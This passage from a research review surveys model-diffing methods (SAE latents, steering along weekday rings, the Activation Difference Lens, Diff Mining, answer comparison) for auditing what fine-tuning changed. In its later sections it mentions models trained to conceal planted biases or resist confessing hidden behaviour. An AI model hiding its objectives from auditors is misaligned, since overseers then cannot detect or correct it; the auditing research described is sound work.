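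A cosine of 0.96 is also a larger change than it sounds, because two equally long activations with that cosine differ by 28% of their length. As with uncentred CKA, a shared offset can hide much of the change. Suppose the offset has length 3 and the part specific to each token has length 1. If training doesn't change the offset, a cosine of 0.96 between the whole activations means a cosine of only 0.6 between the token-specific parts. Subtracting the mean activation might therefore reveal much of the change without an SAE. The latent cosine also needs a baseline, because a small random change can push some latents across the threshold at which they switch on.

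The SAE does provide a set of candidate concepts, which a single number can't. Chopra found the main directions in which activations had moved, added each one to the original activations and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted the affected latents into categories using existing descriptions. At layer 22, latents for computer code made up four of the ten affected by MultiNLI (40%) and five of the 20 affected by GSM8K (25%), although neither task involves programming.

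Chopra also concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network, because it affected 30 latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method always takes the top ten latents for each direction it selects, and it selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The counts therefore reflect how many directions passed the selection threshold, not how many concepts changed.

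## Tests against behaviour and against simpler methods

The measures so far all concern activations. Fine-tuning could tilt or stretch a model's weekday ring without changing what the model writes, because later layers might not respond to the change or might undo it. Researchers can test whether a model uses a shape by moving activations along it and measuring how the outputs change. Even if the model uses the shape, comparing shapes is only worth the effort if it reveals something that simpler comparisons miss.

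### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages. They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The outputs also formed a ring, because the model gives most of its probability to one day and much of the rest to the neighbouring days. They repeated this for months, letters and ages, and found open curves for letters and ages.

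Next, they steered the model from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. On a ring of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from the centroid of any day. At each step, they measured how far the output $p$ was from the nearest point $q$ on the output curve:

$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

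This distance is 0 for identical outputs. It is 0.35 if one output gives all its probability to Monday and the other splits it evenly between Monday and Thursday. The table gives the total deviation over the path, along with the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve:

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
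|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order. Straight-line steering made it jump between non-adjacent days, and the outputs deviated about 2.8 times as much. The researchers also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the fitted activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, with an $R^2$ of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

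The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the correlation is 1 whenever neighbouring values are evenly spaced along both curves, whatever the curves' shapes. The steering results are stronger evidence, but steering along the curve changed only 64 principal directions of the activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This difference can't explain the weekday result, because 49 activations vary in at most 48 directions, but it could account for part of the gap for ages, which had 909 prompts.

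These results suggest a prediction that model diffing could test. If fine-tuning moves the centroids for Monday and Tuesday closer together at layer 28, the model's outputs for the two answers should also become more alike. If the activation curve changes but the outputs don't, later layers have probably compensated. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't compare a base model with a fine-tuned one, and the concepts they studied were also the model's answers. They leave open whether the approach extends to behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, where the outputs form no obvious curve.

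### Seven days or a continuous ring

The smooth transitions depend on steering close to the output. Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2, using the sentences from which they had built their ring. They replaced the activation $a$ at the weekday's token with

$$a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid for the day in the sentence and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the fitted ring. As they moved $u$ around the ring in equal steps, the outputs barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The same contrast appeared with the arithmetic questions from the earlier study, so the two sets of results are compatible. Near the output, a mixture of two days' activations translates fairly directly into a mixture of probabilities. With more layers still to come, the model seems to treat most intermediate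 points as one day or the other.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day. For changes along the ring, sensitivity between the days was 3.71 times its value at the days in Llama, 6.68 times in Mistral-7B and 1.34 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The researchers interpret low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces activations in that region, but acknowledge that this link needs more work. The small ratios for all directions also make the sensitivity result weaker evidence than the steps in the output.

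They then looked for inputs that produce activations between two days:

- **Time of day:** Adding a clock time to a sentence turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, a small fraction of the angle between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" turned it about as much. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along an off-ring direction that separates "late" from "early" changed it by one to two hours.
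- **Uncertainty:** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, not around it. When the two days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when one was certain.
- **Ordinary text:** In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for each day were widely scattered. The researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter then fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

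This is good evidence against treating the arcs as intermediate values, at least for weekdays. No day falls between Monday and Tuesday, so the result may not extend to temperature or colour, which vary continuously.

A comparison of two models' weekday rings should therefore rely on the seven centroids, not on the fitted arcs between them. How far a centroid moves is also a poor guide to the effect on behaviour, since the same small move may do nothing near a day but could change the answer near a boundary. The results for ordinary text are another reason to run both models on the same sentences, because context can shift the whole ring even within one model.

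### Restoring the old shape

A researcher who finds that fine-tuning changed a ring could test its effect by restoring the old arrangement. Let $c_d^{\text{base}}$ and $c_d^{\text{ft}}$ be the centroids for day $d$ in the two models, each measured from the centre of its own ring. When the fine-tuned model reads a sentence about day $d$, the researcher replaces its activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + c_d^{\text{base}} - c_d^{\text{ft}}$$

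This edit restores the day's old position relative to the other days but keeps any shift of the whole ring and everything specific to the sentence. Suppose a model has learned a fictional calendar in which Wednesday follows Monday. If the edit makes the model answer "Tuesday" again when asked which day follows Monday, the new arrangement of the days was contributing to the answer "Wednesday".

The reverse edit, $h + c_d^{\text{ft}} - c_d^{\text{base}}$, imposes the new arrangement on the base model. It might fail even if the change in shape matters, because the base model's later layers may not use the new arrangement. For example, the same steering vector triggered backtracking in a reasoning model but not in its base model. The researcher should therefore try both edits.

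To show that the arrangement is responsible, the researcher could apply the same seven corrections to the wrong days. These edits would be just as large on average but wouldn't restore the ring. The centroids should come from sentences that aren't used for testing, and answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar experiment on questions about adding months. Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% of them correctly. Fine-tuning on the task raised this to 71.9%, and fine-tuning that supervised the geometry of the model's representations raised it to 73.3%. The researchers then found the 16 main directions in which activations at layer 18 differed between the base and fine-tuned models, and copied the fine-tuned model's activations along those directions into the base model. This raised the base model's accuracy to 65.5% or 68.9%,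 depending on which fine-tuned model they copied from, so the small subspace accounted for more than 80% of the improvement.

They also kept most of the performance when they replaced the copied component with its average over all questions with the same answer, so the subspace mainly represents the answer. This shows that the base model's later layers can use an answer supplied by another model, but not that the answer's geometric arrangement matters. The results from supervising the geometry come closer to showing that, although the improved representation of the answer lay outside the planes the researchers had supervised.

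### The average difference between activations

The Activation Difference Lens requires no curve, dictionary or named concept. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

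$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{ij}^{\text{ft}} - h_{ij}^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the position in the passage, and all the activations come from the model's middle layer. The researchers interpreted the five resulting vectors in three ways. The Logit Lens applies the model's output step to a vector to show which tokens the vector makes most likely. Patchscope inserts the vector into a short token-repetition prompt and records the model's prediction. The third method steers the fine-tuned model with the vector.

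They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, including models trained on false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. On unrelated web text, its average difference pointed to tokens such as "culinary", and steering with it turned answers to ordinary prompts into recipes. Across the models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data.

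The researchers then gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. With the lens and up to five questions to the two models, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 30 of the 33 (91%). An agent without the lens did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the lens also identified specific details much more often. Its answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the lens.

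Centred shape measures, such as the Procrustes distance in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), discard the average difference between representations, which is the part the lens uses. The lens, however, misses changes whose displacements add up to zero, as when the seven weekdays exchange places on a ring.

### Differences in next-token scores

A researcher can avoid activations altogether by comparing the scores that two models give to every possible next token. These scores, called logits, become probabilities after a final normalisation. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute the difference for each token $v$ after a piece of text $x$:

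$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

With the recommended settings, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 web passages. It then counts how often each token appears in the 30,000 lists. The method works with any two models that use the same tokens, as long as the researcher can obtain their logits.

This method is closely related to the lens. A token's logit is roughly $w_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_v$ is the token's output vector. If fine-tuning only added a constant vector $\delta$ to $h$, each token's logit would change by $w_v \cdot \delta$ in every context, and all 30,000 lists would be identical. The counts can therefore also show how much the difference depends on the text.

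Kocher and colleagues compared their method with the lens on versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on the false baking facts, diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text. Their method found more relevant tokens at every level of dilution and gave an agent better results. But for the lens they used the Logit Lens version, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. They also tested only one model and one set of facts.

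A harder test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had been trained to conceal its 52 biases about what AI reward models prefer, such as recipes that include chocolate. The tokens with the highest counts related to at least a third of the biases. "AI" appeared in about 60% of the lists and "chocolate" in 12.5%, so the difference probably depended largely on context. The choice of text also mattered. With multilingual passages, the lists included words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

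Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had, which is easier than discovering the biases. "Chocolate" is a strong clue, but an auditor who saw "math" would be unlikely to guess that the bias was to reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. It would help to know how many of the 52 biases would seem to match an unrelated list of words.

The method can also separate several changes. The researchers arranged the positive differences in a matrix, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated it as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices. This groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and computer code, one group contained baking terms and another words related to code. A third contained fragments of words in capital letters from the headings in the training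 documents.

### Comparing answers alone

The simplest approach uses only the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers then grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model gives shorter answers. They compared this with a method that feeds the answers to a separate "reader" model and looks for SAE latents that are active more often on one model's answers. Neither method uses the internal states of the models being compared.

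A language model judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts where the behaviour appears and the judge can tell which answer shows it more. Accuracy is how often that answer comes from the predicted model. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%. The hypothesis that its answers are shorter had a frequency of 82.6%, and its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

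The two methods were similar in accuracy and frequency overall. The language model's hypotheses described behaviour in broader terms, while the SAE method tended to identify wording or formatting. When comparing two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the language model found more tables, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens. The researchers confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Nobody had planted this difference and Google hadn't documented it, so the result shows the approach can find real changes.

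Both methods failed on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption. Even on those, fewer than 7% of the answers from either model showed it, with no significant difference between the models. Kempf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a method with access to the model's internal states might have found the assumption. That would be the strongest reason to use such a method. Better prompts might also have worked, since the model did show the assumption when they asked it what to wear to a wedding.

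### Models with a planted change

Most of these tests use models, often called model organisms, in which researchers have planted a change. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can score different methods on the same task. They can't count what a method missed after ordinary post-training, because nobody has a complete list of what changed.

The test is informative only if the change is hard enough to find. *AuditBench* (2026) trains its models to resist confessing, because a model that readily describes its hidden behaviour is too easy to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports this concern with audits of models that had planted biases. Auditors who could only talk to a model tended to be more successful when it mentioned its bias more often (rank correlation 0.79).

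Narrow fine-tuning can also make the change too easy to find from the inside. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation with

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\, h^{\text{ft}}$$

where $P$ projects onto the average difference. This removes the constant shift and leaves the other directions alone. The edited models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting. The exception was Gemma-3-1B, where even replacing the activation along unrelated directions did some harm.

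Diluting the training data had a similar effect. Adding one-tenth as much unrelated text greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of unrelated text and original training data, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models, especially Llama-3.2-1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction.

Broader training leaves much fainter traces. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing when they applied the lens to ordinary chat tuning. When they compared a base model with a version that had been both chat-tuned and narrowly fine-tuned, the agent still identified the narrow topic about as well as before. Success on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a company's next release. However, Kocher and colleagues report one broader example, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning,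 where the highest-scoring tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

A narrow test mainly rewards detecting a constant shift, which matters for manifold methods. A centred measure might score poorly on it despite being good at finding changes in shape. A method that reports the shift might score well even if its geometric part contributes nothing.

### A fair contest

No published study appears to have used the same fine-tuned models to test a manifold method against the Activation Difference Lens, Diff Mining or simply comparing the models' answers. The closest test is by Kassem and colleagues, who compared their Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, but a crosscoder finds single directions rather than manifolds.

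In a fair comparison, the same auditing agent would receive the results of one method at a time, with the same number of questions to the models and the same amount of computing. The researcher should choose the concepts for the manifold method before seeing the models. Otherwise, choosing to examine weekdays would already reveal part of the answer.

Some of the planted changes should alter relations between concepts without favouring one topic. One option would be to train a model on the fictional calendar, diluted with ordinary text. The researcher would have to check that this training rearranged the ring, since the model could learn the new order as a separate rule without changing the ring. The comparison should also include models fine-tuned only on ordinary text, to show how often each method reports a planted change when there isn't one.
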